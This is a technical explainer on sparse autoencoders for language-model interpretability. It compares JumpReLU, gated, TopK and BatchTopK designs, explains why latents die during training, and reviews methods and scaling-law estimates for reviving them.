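For a single latent with a decoder direction of length one and a true strength of x, staying active adds λ to the loss and switching off adds x². The best activation is therefore x if x exceeds √λ and zero otherwise, a rule statisticians call hard thresholding. With λ = 0.04 the cut-off is 0.2, the same as for the L1 penalty with λ = 0.4 in the earlier example, but a latent that should be 1 now stays at 1 instead of falling to 0.8.

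This loss has no loss bias. Suppose the SAE with the lowest loss has an L0 of 50. If another JumpReLU SAE with the same width and L0 had a smaller error, its loss would be even lower, which is a contradiction. Any avoidable error in a trained JumpReLU SAE must therefore come from search failure.

The difficulty lies in the search. The number of active latents changes only when a pre-activation crosses its threshold, so on almost every token a tiny change to the threshold has no effect and the gradient is zero. Averaged over all tokens, however, the loss does change smoothly:

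d(average loss)/dθ = (I − λ) · (density of pre-activations at θ)

Here, I is the average increase in squared error from switching the latent off on a token where its pre-activation equals θ. For the single latent above, I is θ². If its threshold is 0.15 and λ is 0.04, each token on which the latent switches off as the threshold rises adds 0.0225 to the error and reduces the penalty by 0.04. The gradient is therefore negative, and gradient descent raises the threshold until it reaches 0.2, where θ² equals λ.

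Training estimates this gradient from a batch of 4,096 tokens, none of which is likely to fall exactly on the threshold. *Jumping Ahead* uses a straight-through estimator, which runs the network with its true jumps but substitutes an invented slope when calculating gradients. The slope is nonzero only for pre-activations in a window of width ε around the threshold, and the estimate is the average of (I − λ)/ε over the batch, with tokens outside the window counting as zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues showed that this is a kernel density estimate, a standard way of estimating a density from a sample. A narrow window makes the estimate noisy because it catches few tokens, and a wide one makes it biased because it includes tokens far from the threshold. They settled on ε = 0.001 for activations scaled to a mean squared length of one. The shape of the window made little difference.

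The sparsity penalty adjusts only the thresholds. All other weights are trained only to reduce reconstruction error, so the penalty doesn't shrink the activations.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues trained JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs with 131,000 latents on layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, using 8 billion tokens for each SAE. At equal L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently raised the model's prediction loss less than gated SAEs did, and about as much as TopK SAEs or slightly less. The researchers present these results as curves and call JumpReLU a mild improvement.

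Gated and JumpReLU SAEs can express exactly the same encoders, and in this experiment they had the same width and the same data. The gated SAEs' additional loss must therefore come from how they are trained. A likely cause is the L1 penalty on the gate, which no longer directly affects how strongly latents fire but still influences which ones fire. The penalty also affects the magnitude path through the directions it shares with the gate.

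JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs do, and people find these latents harder to interpret at high L0. They make up less than 0.06% of the dictionary but still affect L0. If 79 of 131,072 latents each fired on a tenth of all tokens, they would add about eight active latents per token. In June 2024, Anthropic found the same kind of latent when it compared TopK and gated SAEs with standard ones. It concluded that methods that reduce shrinkage commonly produce these latents, and judged them harmful only at high L0. *Jumping Ahead* raises the possibility that gated SAEs are already close to the best that an SAE without such latents can do. If so, some of JumpReLU's advantage comes from these few frequently active latents.

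### TopK and BatchTopK

Gao and colleagues dispense with both the penalty and the threshold. Their encoder is

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec))

which keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the others to zero. The loss is the squared error, plus an auxiliary term (AuxK) that revives dead latents. With no penalty on activations there is no pressure to shrink them, and the user sets L0 directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it.

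At a width of 32,768, TopK SAEs reconstructed better than ReLU SAEs at every L0 in the comparison. At a fixed L0 of 128, their advantage grew with width because their error fell faster. When Gao and colleagues inserted SAEs with 131,072 latents into GPT-2 small, TopK's advantage over ReLU was greater in the model's predictions than in squared error.

TopK's main drawback is that k is the same for every token, which can add a lot of error. For example, one token might have concepts with strengths of 4, 0.5 and 0.2, and another might have concepts with strengths of 4, 3 and 2, all in orthogonal directions. With k = 2, TopK uses a latent for the concept of strength 0.5 and leaves out the one of strength 2, so the total squared error is 0.04 + 4 = 4.04. If the four active latents could be divided freely between the tokens, they would cover the concepts of strength 4, 4, 3 and 2, and the total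 error would be 0.29. Gao and colleagues recognised this problem and wrote that it would be better to constrain the average number of active latents.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, let the number of active latents vary between tokens by pooling all pre-activations in a batch of B tokens and keeping the B × k largest. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the change in terms of constrained optimization, where TopK gives each token its own penalty for an additional active latent and BatchTopK applies one penalty to the whole batch. An SAE trained this way on GPT-2 small used one latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were beginning-of-text markers, whose activations contain little information.

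Selecting activations across a batch makes a token's code depend on the other tokens in that batch. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the selection with a single threshold for all latents. They estimate it by averaging the smallest activation kept in each of several batches.

"BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders" reports results for SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 3,072 to 24,576 latents, and on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384. At an L0 of 32, BatchTopK had a lower squared error than TopK on both models and raised the prediction loss less. It also beat JumpReLU on both measures on GPT-2. On Gemma, its squared error was lower than JumpReLU's at every L0 tested, but it raised the prediction loss less than JumpReLU only at an L0 of 16, the lowest tested.

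A TopK SAE also becomes specialised to the k it was trained with. When Gao and colleagues raised k above its training value, the error fell slightly further, then rose substantially. Latents ranked below the top k on an input don't contribute to its reconstruction during training, so their pre-activations need not be useful as activation strengths. Adding a second loss computed with 4k active latents, at one eighth of the weight, removes the problem but slightly increases the error at k itself. A badly chosen k also distorts the latents themselves, a separate problem discussed with the planted data.

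### Why correcting the strengths closes only part of the gap

Gated, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders avoid shrinkage, but the error they remove may have other causes. Gao and colleagues tested whether shrinkage was responsible with their refinement procedure, which keeps the active latents and the decoder fixed and re-optimizes only the latents' strengths.

This refinement raised activations on average in ReLU SAEs, as expected if a penalty had lowered them. In TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and showed no overall trend up or down. Reconstruction improved noticeably in both. The improvement in TopK SAEs means that their encoders estimate activations imperfectly even without shrinkage, presumably because interference between directions makes the estimates noisy. The ReLU SAEs were still worse than the TopK SAEs after refinement.

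A reconstruction depends on the dictionary, which latents are active, and their strengths. Refinement sets the strengths to their optimal values, so it removes any difference in error that comes from them. The TopK SAEs that still have lower error after refinement must have a better dictionary, activate better latents on each token, or both.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also showed that loss bias on language models includes much more than shrunken activations. They froze the encoder and decoder directions of an L1 SAE on the one-layer model and trained a new scale and bias for the strength of each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to a gated SAE trained from scratch. Since the repaired SAE could express the same encoders as the gated SAE, the rest of the gap reflects differences in what the two SAEs learned in training.

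To compare the dictionaries alone, Rajamanoharan and colleagues discarded the encoders and used a greedy search algorithm to choose both the latents and their strengths. Among SAEs trained to a low L0, the gated ones consistently had better dictionaries. But the best L1 dictionary, from an SAE with a training L0 of about 99, was almost as good as the best gated dictionary, from an SAE with a training L0 between 20 and 30. An L1 penalty strong enough to produce a very sparse code evidently damages the dictionary much more than a weak one does.

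Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a weak L1 penalty and imposing a threshold or a fixed k afterwards sometimes gives better reconstruction than reaching the same L0 with a strong penalty.

### Which design is best

Each of the 2024 papers ranks its own design first. Gao and colleagues rank TopK best overall, although in their curves its squared error is only comparable to that of gated SAEs at 32,768 latents. *Jumping Ahead* ranks JumpReLU level with TopK or slightly above it, and gated SAEs below both. Bussmann and colleagues rank BatchTopK above TopK and, in squared error, above JumpReLU.

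The papers disagree partly because they tested different designs. A month before *Jumping Ahead* appeared, Gao and colleagues tested an earlier threshold design, ProLU, which used a different approximate gradient and did worse than TopK. The papers also used different measures. *Jumping Ahead* relies mainly on prediction loss, and JumpReLU still did better on that measure at higher L0 when Bussmann and colleagues tested it on Gemma. *Jumping Ahead* also trained its SAEs on 8 billion tokens, while Bussmann and colleagues trained theirs on 1 billion. JumpReLU may benefit more from long training because training adjusts each threshold using only the few tokens whose pre-activations fall near it.

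Once its final threshold is set, a BatchTopK SAE is a JumpReLU SAE in which all latents share the same θ. So if BatchTopK has a lower squared error at the same L0, JumpReLU training must have missed a better solution that its architecture could represent. Bussmann and colleagues could match L0 only approximately by adjusting λ, but their comparison still suggests that the JumpReLU design avoids the loss bias of L1 while introducing some search failure, at least with their training budget.

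Moving away from L1 matters more than the choice among the newer designs. Gao and colleagues and Rajamanoharan and colleagues both found that L1 SAEs did clearly worse than newer designs. The differences among the newer designs are small, and which one does best depends on the model, the L0 or the measure.

None of these autoencoders comes close to removing the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues fitted their GPT-4 scaling formula to TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. The formula gives a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.42 for 131,072 latents with 32 active, and none of that error comes from L1 shrinkage.

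### Recipes in 2025 and 2026

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used JumpReLU for Google's SAEs on Gemma 2. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) did the same for every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) released this second collection in December 2025. The model card for one of its releases, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, lists SAEs with 16,000 to 1 million latents and L0 targets from 10–20 up to 60–150. For most uses, it recommends 64,000 or 256,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60.

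*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists three changes to the loss. The first makes the sparsity penalty quadratic. *Jumping Ahead* had proposed a penalty of this kind, λ(L0/target − 1)², which lets the user choose L0 in advance, much as TopK does. The second adds a penalty that prevents latents from firing too often. The third adds a version of the Matryoshka loss, which requires small nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own. This is meant to reduce feature absorption, where a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a more general latent should cover.

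The frequency penalty and the Matryoshka loss both reward something other than the lowest error at a given width and L0, so they bring back some loss bias. Designers accept this bias in exchange for latents that are easier to use. Part of the reconstruction error in such SAEs therefore comes from a deliberate tradeoff, and another SAE of equal width and L0 is not better just because its FVU is lower.

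Anthropic also trains JumpReLU SAEs. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues described its methods in *Circuits Updates* (January 2025) and asked readers to treat them as preliminary. According to a later post, *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, most people ignored the description because it included no benchmarks or sample code. The post recommends the method to people who have given up on JumpReLU and notes that it is now available in SAELens, a widely used SAE library. It also reports that most practitioners use BatchTopK, because it is much easier to train and is also considered state of the art.

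Several recent papers use or describe BatchTopK SAEs. *A bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* announces open BatchTopK SAEs with a Matryoshka loss for two Gemma 2 models and one Gemma 3 model, and notes that their settings were not aggressively optimized. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains all its SAEs with BatchTopK and then switches to a fixed threshold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the same procedure. An SAE that selects by rank in training and by threshold in use can reasonably be called either TopK or JumpReLU, so the labels are becoming less distinct. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes Llama Scope, a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, as TopK-style in one place and as JumpReLU in another.

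Published error figures for the newer designs come from many widths, models and values of L0. In 2026, for example, Chaudhry and colleagues reported an FVU of 0.24 for their TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m at an L0 of 32.

Training budgets also vary. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained its BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B for 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what Bussmann and colleagues used on the same layer. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the loss of their gated and L1 SAEs didn't level off until slightly more than a billion tokens. Convergence depends on width and learning rate, so 50 million tokens may be enough for a small dictionary, but stopping this early can leave avoidable error whichever activation function the SAE uses.

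## Why do latents die, and how are they brought back?

Every encoder described so far sets weak responses to zero, and training barely updates a latent on tokens where its output is zero. This usually does no harm, because the latent fires on other tokens. But if it stops firing on all tokens, training can no longer correct it, and it tends to stay inactive for the rest of the run. Such a dead latent uses memory and compute without contributing to any reconstruction. When Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died.

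### The zero gradient

Let e = x − x̂ be the error on one token. For a single latent, let p be the pre-activation, z = σ(p) the activation, w the encoder direction and d the decoder direction. The gradients of the squared error are

gradient for d = −2 z e

gradient for w = −2 (d · e) σ′(p) (x − b_dec)

With a ReLU, both z and the slope σ′(p) are zero whenever p is negative. Both gradients are then zero, no matter how large the error is or how much of it the latent could have removed. The gradients for the latent's bias and from an L1 penalty are also zero, because they contain the same slope.

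Suppose a latent with zero bias fires on only three inputs, with encoder responses of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Then one large update lowers the bias to −1, so the pre-activations become −0.1, −0.5 and −0.8 and the latent stops firing. Suppose also that the error on the first input has a component of 1.5 along d, and that λ is 0.4. If the latent were active on that input, the gradient for its bias would be −2 × 1.5 + 0.4 = −2.6, and gradient descent would raise the bias. But the activation function has zero slope at negative pre-activations, so the gradient is zero and the bias stays at −1. The gradient would be zero whether the latent were 0.1 short of firing, as it is here, or 10 short.

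In a TopK encoder, the slope is one for the k largest pre-activations and zero for the rest, so a latent can have a positive pre-activation on every token and still be dead if k others always exceed it. It may return by accident when the pre-activations of other latents fall. A ReLU latent can also return by accident, because a change in the shared offset b_dec shifts every pre-activation. In a JumpReLU encoder, the threshold of a silent latent still receives a gradient when a pre-activation lands in the narrow window around it. Outside that window, the latent receives no gradient, like dead latents in the other two encoders.

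### What stops latents from firing

An L1 penalty can stop a latent from activating before its decoder direction has become useful, because the penalty acts at full strength from the first step, when the decoder directions are still random. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√768 ≈ 0.036 with any given vector. If the error has length one, raising the latent's activation reduces the squared error at a rate of only about 0.07, and a penalty coefficient λ above that pushes the activation down.

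Templeton, Batson and Henighan (Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, February 2024) found traces of this process in latents that were almost dead. In very wide SAEs, most latents belonged to a cluster that fired extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. Neel Nanda had noticed that their encoder directions were nearly identical, while their decoder directions were indistinguishable from random ones. Templeton et al. proposed that these latents had never learned a useful decoder direction. Each time such a latent fired, the gradient lowered its weights on the active neurons, until almost all its remaining weight lay on a few neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. After the encoder subtracts its offset, those neurons supply a nearly constant input, so weights on them act as an additional negative bias. This accounts for the shared encoder direction, and random decoder directions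 are to be expected in latents that never learned anything.

The penalty can't be the only cause, because the 90% died under TopK, which has no penalty. Under TopK, a small early lead can sustain itself because only the latents in the top k receive gradients. Those latents get better at reconstructing, while the others aren't updated and fall further behind.

A larger k didn't consistently reduce the share of dead latents in the TopK SAEs that Chaudhry and colleagues trained without any revival method, which suggests that competition for places in the top k isn't the only reason latents die. On Pythia-70m, 2.3% of 4,096 latents were dead at k = 16, but 13.9% at k = 32 and 12.0% at k = 128. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share fell from 88% to 80% between k = 32 and k = 64 and then stayed there.

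Chaudhry and colleagues attribute dead latents to correlated dictionary directions, and the clearest evidence comes from their synthetic data. They planted 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time, and mixed a common component into each direction. Few TopK latents died without the common component, but 97.7% died at k = 16 when it was strong enough to give pairs of directions an expected cosine of 0.9. Each planted direction then has a cosine of about 0.95 with the common component, so almost all of every activation lies along one line. The latents best aligned with that line presumably take most of the k places on every token. Few directions in a language model overlap this much. In the SAEs trained on Pythia-70m, some pairs of decoder directions reached a cosine of 0.99, but 90% of the recorded values were below about 0.33.

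A high learning rate makes the single large update in the example above more likely, but the evidence on learning rates is mostly anecdotal. In its 2023 experiments, Anthropic saw more dead latents with high learning rates, small batches, repeated data and long training, but it didn't test these factors in isolation. Gao and colleagues had been training an SAE at a learning rate chosen for fast progress, about four times the best rate for training to convergence. When they lowered it, they noticed that the number of dead latents fell.

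### Dead or merely rare

A latent for an obscure chemical compound may fire once in several million tokens and still do its job. Researchers can't tell it from a dead latent without waiting long enough, and they have chosen very different waiting times. If a latent fires independently on each token with probability q, the chance that it stays silent for T tokens is about exp(−qT):

| Silent period that counts as dead | Fires once per million tokens | Once per 10 million | Once per 100 million |
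|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 14% | 82% | 98% |
| 10 million tokens | 0.005% | 37% | 90% |
| 102 million tokens | almost 0 | 0.004% | 36% |

Anthropic counted a latent as dead after 2 million tokens without firing when it used ghost gradients, and after about 102 million when it used resampling. Both methods are described below. A threshold of 10 million tokens has since become common. Real concepts cluster in particular documents, so a rare latent will go long stretches without firing more often than the table suggests.

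The distinction between dead and rare latents matters more as dictionaries grow. With 32 active latents out of 16.8 million, the average latent fires about 19 times in 10 million tokens, so one that fires at a twentieth of the average rate would often count as dead. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithm of the firing rate roughly follows a bell curve, so many latents fire far less often than the average. Some of the dead latents reported for very wide SAEs are probably rare instead.

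The count of dead latents can also be too low. The latents in Anthropic's rarely firing cluster still fired occasionally, so many of them were not counted as dead even though they contributed almost nothing. Longer training made more of them stop firing, which raised the count without making the dictionary worse. Gao and colleagues found no separate cluster of this kind in their TopK SAEs, perhaps partly because their auxiliary loss retrains any latent that fires less than about once in 10 million tokens.

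### Resampling

Anthropic's 2023 method gives dead latents new weights and lets them start again. It trained each SAE for a million steps with 8,192 tokens per step, and resampled after 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 steps:

1. Find every latent that has not fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
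4. Scale that input to length one and make it the latent's decoder direction.
5. Use the same direction for the encoder, at a fifth of the average length of the live latents' encoder vectors, and set the bias to zero.
6. Reset the optimizer's running averages for all the weights that have changed.

Squaring the loss concentrates the new latents on the inputs where the SAE does worst. An input with a loss of 3 is nine times as likely to be drawn as one with a loss of 1. The short encoder vector makes the new latent fire only weakly at first, so it doesn't disrupt the latents that already work. The optimizer, Adam, bases its updates on averages of past gradients, and without the last step it would carry the old latent's averages over to the new one.

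Anthropic reported that resampling gave a lower total loss than leaving dead latents alone or giving them new random weights. But the loss jumped each time latents were resampled, and resampling too often made training diverge. Resampling also became less effective as SAEs grew. In January 2024, Jermyn and Templeton wrote that very large SAEs could easily have more than half their latents dead despite resampling.

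### Ghost gradients

Jermyn and Templeton proposed ghost gradients as a replacement. Instead of overwriting a dead latent's weights, the method provides a substitute for the missing gradient. A latent qualifies once it has been silent for 2 million tokens. Each training step then includes extra work:

1. Run the SAE normally and record the error e.
2. Run it again with only the dead latents, replacing the ReLU with an exponential function.
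3. Scale the resulting output to half the length of e.
4. Measure the squared difference between the scaled output and e.
5. Rescale this number to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss and add it to the total loss.

The exponential function and its slope are positive everywhere, so a pre-activation of −5 still receives a gradient. Since the output is shorter than the error it should match, the gradient tends to raise the dead latents' pre-activations. It also turns their decoder directions towards whatever the live latents leave out. The gradient computation treats the scaling factors as constants.

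This left very few dead latents, often none, and the SAEs performed at least as well as resampled ones with the same number of live latents. It also roughly doubled the compute, which Jermyn and Templeton considered worthwhile for large SAEs. If 60% of a million latents would die under resampling, 400,000 would survive. The same compute could train an SAE with 500,000 latents using ghost gradients, and almost all of them would survive.

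Anthropic used ghost gradients for only a few months. In February 2024, Conerly reported a bug that had marked all latents as dead at the start of training, so that every one of them received ghost gradients. Removing the bug made the training loss worse. Ghost gradients had been a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in first experiments on larger ones. Researchers at Google DeepMind replicated the method and found that it did worse than resampling. In March, Conerly and colleagues wrote that several of their earlier improvements no longer helped after bug fixes and other changes to training. Anthropic's two posts on ghost gradients now link to that update for its changed views. The effect of the bug still suggests that giving every latent a signal at the start of training may help, and later recipes are also designed to do this.

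### AuxK

Gao and colleagues kept the idea of training dead latents on the leftover error but made it much cheaper. Their auxiliary loss, AuxK, flags a latent once it has been silent for 10 million tokens. On each token, it selects the flagged latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and decodes only these to produce ê, a reconstruction of the error:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α ‖e − ê‖²

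The weight α is typically 1/32. A dead latent now has to exceed only other dead latents, not the live ones that have kept it out of the top k. If it is among the 512, its encoder and decoder both receive gradients that move it towards something the SAE fails to reconstruct. Once it fires normally, it is no longer flagged as dead and trains like any other latent.

AuxK increases compute by only about 10%, because the encoder has already calculated all the pre-activations, which is the expensive step. Gao and colleagues set the number of selected latents to a power of two near half the number of entries in the activation, and found that the exact settings mattered little. They divide the auxiliary error on each token by the size of the leftover error, because the leftover error shrinks during training. In very large runs, the auxiliary loss occasionally produced invalid numbers, and they then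 set it to zero to keep the run from collapsing.

The extra term could in principle introduce loss bias, because minimizing it is not the same as minimizing reconstruction error. But the term is zero when no latent is flagged as dead, so an SAE with no dead latents minimizes squared error alone.

### Keeping latents alive from the start

In April 2024, Conerly and colleagues described a recipe that used neither resampling nor ghost gradients, because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. The penalty weight λ rises from zero to its full value over the first 5% of steps (10,000 in a typical run of 200,000), which gives the decoder directions time to become useful before the penalty becomes strong. The learning rate falls to zero over the last 20% of the run. The encoder starts as a copy of the decoder, so that each latent initially fires on inputs that its own direction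 can help to reconstruct. Conerly and colleagues did not test every part separately, so their results don't isolate the warm-up's contribution. They thought the most important change for the loss was letting decoder vectors vary in length and including that length in the penalty.

Conerly and colleagues went further in their January 2025 recipe for JumpReLU SAEs. They increase the sparsity weight from the start of training to the end, and they set the initial encoder biases so that each of the m latents fires on a fraction 10,000/m of the data. In an SAE with a million latents, each one initially fires on 1% of tokens, or about 330 tokens in every batch of 32,768. About 10,000 latents are initially active per token, and training reduces this number to the intended L0.

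The recipe also adds a pre-activation loss, a small penalty on latents that don't fire. For each latent with threshold θ and decoder vector d, it is

λ_P · ReLU(θ − f) · ‖d‖

In the published formula, f is the latent's activation, which is zero when the latent is silent. As written, the penalty would therefore act mainly on the threshold, which stays positive, so it could not revive a latent whose pre-activations are all negative. The penalty's name suggests that f should be the pre-activation. In that case, the penalty grows with the distance between the pre-activation and the threshold, and its gradient steadily raises the pre-activations of silent latents. Unlike AuxK, it pushes them to fire without training them to reconstruct any particular error.

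The weight λ_P is only 3 × 10⁻⁶. It has to be tiny because the penalty applies to a latent on every token where it doesn't fire, which is nearly every token, while the other parts of the loss act on a latent only when it fires. For the same reason, the penalty never disappears, even when every latent is in use, and it slightly biases the loss. Conerly and colleagues call the penalty extremely helpful against dead latents but give no figures.

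TopK training can have a warm-up too. Developers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, report success with starting at a large k and gradually lowering it. They have also reduced the number of dead latents by replacing the Adam optimizer with Muon or Signum. Their training library, *sparsify*, supports the k schedule and both optimizers.

### Dead-latent rates

The following rates can't be compared directly because the SAEs differ in model, width and training budget. The GPT-2 and GPT-4 figures come from Gao and colleagues, the Pythia and Llama figures from Chaudhry and colleagues, and the remaining figure from Anthropic's April 2024 recipe.

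| SAE | Latents | Countermeasures | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK on GPT-2 small, 2024 | 2 million | None | up to 90% |
| TopK on GPT-4, 2024 | 16 million | AuxK, encoder copied from decoder | 7% |
| L1 on Anthropic models, 2024 | Various | Warm-up, learning-rate decay, encoder copied from decoder | under 1% |
| TopK on Pythia-70m, 2026 | 4,096 | No resampling or auxiliary loss | 2–14% |
| TopK on Llama 3.1 8B, 2026 | 131,072 | No resampling or auxiliary loss | 80–88% |

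Gao and colleagues attribute most of their improvement to the combination of AuxK and the copied encoder. When they used either or both, the number of dead latents rose sharply early in training and then generally fell. They stopped training the 16-million-latent SAE before it converged, so its share of dead latents (7%, or more than a million) might have fallen further.

Dead latents seem hardest to prevent in very wide SAEs. In April 2024, Conerly and colleagues reported no problems with SAEs of up to several million latents, but warned that the error at the start of training grows with width and might cause trouble in sufficiently large SAEs. Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest SAE of that year were alive. About 65% were therefore dead, though some of these may just have fired rarely.

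TopK SAEs beat the older designs in the comparison by Gao and colleagues, and dead latents don't explain the difference. They resampled the ReLU and gated SAEs on GPT-2 four times during training, and on GPT-4 they used a penalty warm-up instead. The older SAEs ended up with few dead latents, about as many as the TopK SAEs or fewer.

The lowest dead-latent rate that Chaudhry and colleagues report for a language model is 1.3%, for their adaptive elastic net design on Pythia-70m at an L0 of about 34. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same design still had 39% to 55% dead latents. They suggest that some of these are dead because 400 million training tokens may be too few to activate highly specialised latents. The average firing rate doesn't support this explanation very well. With 32 of 131,072 latents active per token, each latent would fire about 98,000 times in 400 million tokens if all were used equally.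 For rarity alone to explain a dead latent, its concept would have to be thousands of times rarer than average, and there are more common concepts that an SAE of this width could represent instead.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs lose latents at low L0 even on planted data, where rarity can be ruled out as the cause. Even the rarest planted directions in their benchmark are set to fire about once in 2,000 samples, and there are four times as many directions as latents, so every latent has something common enough to learn. They gave each nested part of the dictionary its own auxiliary loss, which reduced the number of dead latents but did not eliminate them.

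## How much reconstruction error do dead latents cause?

Even if 90% of an SAE's latents die, its reconstruction error may be only about a fifth higher, assuming the GPT-4 scaling law roughly applies. The increase is small because error changes slowly with the number of working latents.

### An estimate from the scaling law

Suppose that dead latents do nothing except make the dictionary narrower. An SAE with n latents, of which a fraction f are dead, then has the same error as a healthy SAE with (1 − f)n latents. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted in 2024 gives this error directly. They trained with AuxK, which left almost no dead latents, so n in their formula is in effect the number of live latents. For k = 32, dead latents multiply the reducible term by

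(1 − f)^(−0.163)

and leave the error floor at 0.199. For an SAE with 2²⁰ latents (about a million), this gives:

| Share dead | Live latents | Reducible term | Total FVU | Rise in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,049,000 | 0.157 | 0.356 | |
| 7% | 975,000 | 0.159 | 0.358 | 0.5% |
| 65% | 367,000 | 0.186 | 0.385 | 8% |
| 90% | 105,000 | 0.228 | 0.427 | 20% |

The last three shares come from the widest GPT-4 SAE, Anthropic's largest SAE of 2024, and a GPT-2 SAE trained without countermeasures. Allowing more active latents hardly changes the result. At k = 128, losing 90% of the latents adds 0.066 to the FVU, compared with 0.071 at k = 32. Gao and colleagues say that SAEs with many dead latents have substantially worse error, which would be consistent with a rise of 20%.

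The estimate is too low if the surviving latents are worse than those of a healthy narrow SAE. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe how this can happen. In some models, a few entries of the activation have a large and nearly constant value on every input, so the mean activation is large compared with the variation around it. Before training starts, latents that point away from the mean never fire, and latents that point strongly along it fire on every input. A latent that always fires uses one of the k places to add something that the constant offset could supply without using any. If half of 32 places went to such latents, the SAE would in effect have k = 16. The formula then gives an FVU of 0.407 at full width, slightly worse than losing 80% of the latents at k = 32.

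Training can correct this by learning the mean, but only slowly when the mean is large. Subtracting the mean before training fixes it immediately. On AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, this reduced the share of latents that were dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. Language models seem to be much less affected. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried, while on the worst of their other models at least 75% of latents stayed dead even with AuxK. Treating dead latents as lost width is therefore a reasonable approximation for language models.

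Dead latents can also make an error floor look higher than it is. If widening the dictionary adds mostly dead latents, the error stops falling even though more live latents would reduce it. In the sparsest SAEs in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), extra width had no measurable effect on validation error, perhaps because training did not revive their dead latents. This problem is less likely to affect the GPT-4 fit, because AuxK kept nearly all latents alive in the SAEs used for it.

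### What happens when latents come back

The natural test is to revive dead latents and change nothing else. Tang and colleagues did this for layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained SAEs with 131,072 latents for 30,000 steps of 4,096 activations each, or about 123 million activations in total, with and without resampling after 5,000 steps. The SAE with resampling converged faster and reached a lower final loss.

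Their description doesn't give the size of this gain or the number of latents revived, so it confirms the direction of the effect but can't be used to test the estimate. Having more live latents also may not be the only cause of the gain. Resampling points the new latents at inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, which may give them better directions than training from a random start would have. In such a short run, faster convergence could also account for part of the difference.

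Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, provide numbers. An ordinary encoder direction responds more strongly to a longer activation, even if the activation's direction is the same. Naihin and Stambler replaced this response with one that depends mainly on the cosine between the two, and let training decide how much the length should count. They compared both encoders on Qwen3-8B, an open language model from Alibaba. With AuxK switched off, the cosine encoder had fewer dead latents in all three comparisons and explained more of the variance:

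| Dead, ordinary encoder | Dead, cosine encoder | Measured gain in explained variance | Gain expected from the scaling law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61.0% | 41.1% | 3.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 82.8% | 72.4% | 1.6 points | 2.6 points |
| 78.3% | 28.1% | 7.6 points | 5.9 points |

The paper reports the measured gains as percentages, though elsewhere it uses percentages to mean percentage points. The last column applies the GPT-4 formula to the paper's usual settings of 65,536 latents and k = 80. The formula comes from a different model, so close agreement would be a coincidence. Still, the gains are of the expected size, and the largest comes from the comparison with the most revived latents.

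With AuxK on, neither encoder had dead latents, and both explained 77% of the variance. Most of the cosine encoder's gain without AuxK therefore probably came from its additional live latents, since an advantage from another source should have remained with AuxK on.

In the same paper, the ordinary SAE had an explained variance of −184 on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations, because its reconstructions were far too long. An error that large would dominate any pooled average, so the overall figure of 0.77 must be based on different tokens or a different weighting. The measured gains may therefore not correspond exactly to changes in FVU.

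### The adaptive elastic net

Chaudhry and colleagues tried to keep latents alive through the main loss, without resampling or an auxiliary term. Their adaptive elastic net SAE has a ReLU encoder and minimizes

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ Σ wᵢzᵢ + λ₂‖z‖²

The middle term is an L1 penalty with a separate weight for each latent. Training keeps a running average mᵢ of every latent's activation, and calls the mean of the most active 5% of these averages r. With the settings used on Llama, the weight is

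wᵢ = √(r/mᵢ), limited to between 0.01 and 10

A latent with an average of r has a weight of 1, one with an average of r/25 has a weight of 5, and one with an average of r/100 or less has the maximum weight of 10. These weights are meant to spare useful latents from shrinkage and suppress those that respond only to interference. Applied from the start of training, they would kill any latent that is slow to become useful, because its average would fall and its penalty would rise, so all weights are equal for the first 4,000 steps.

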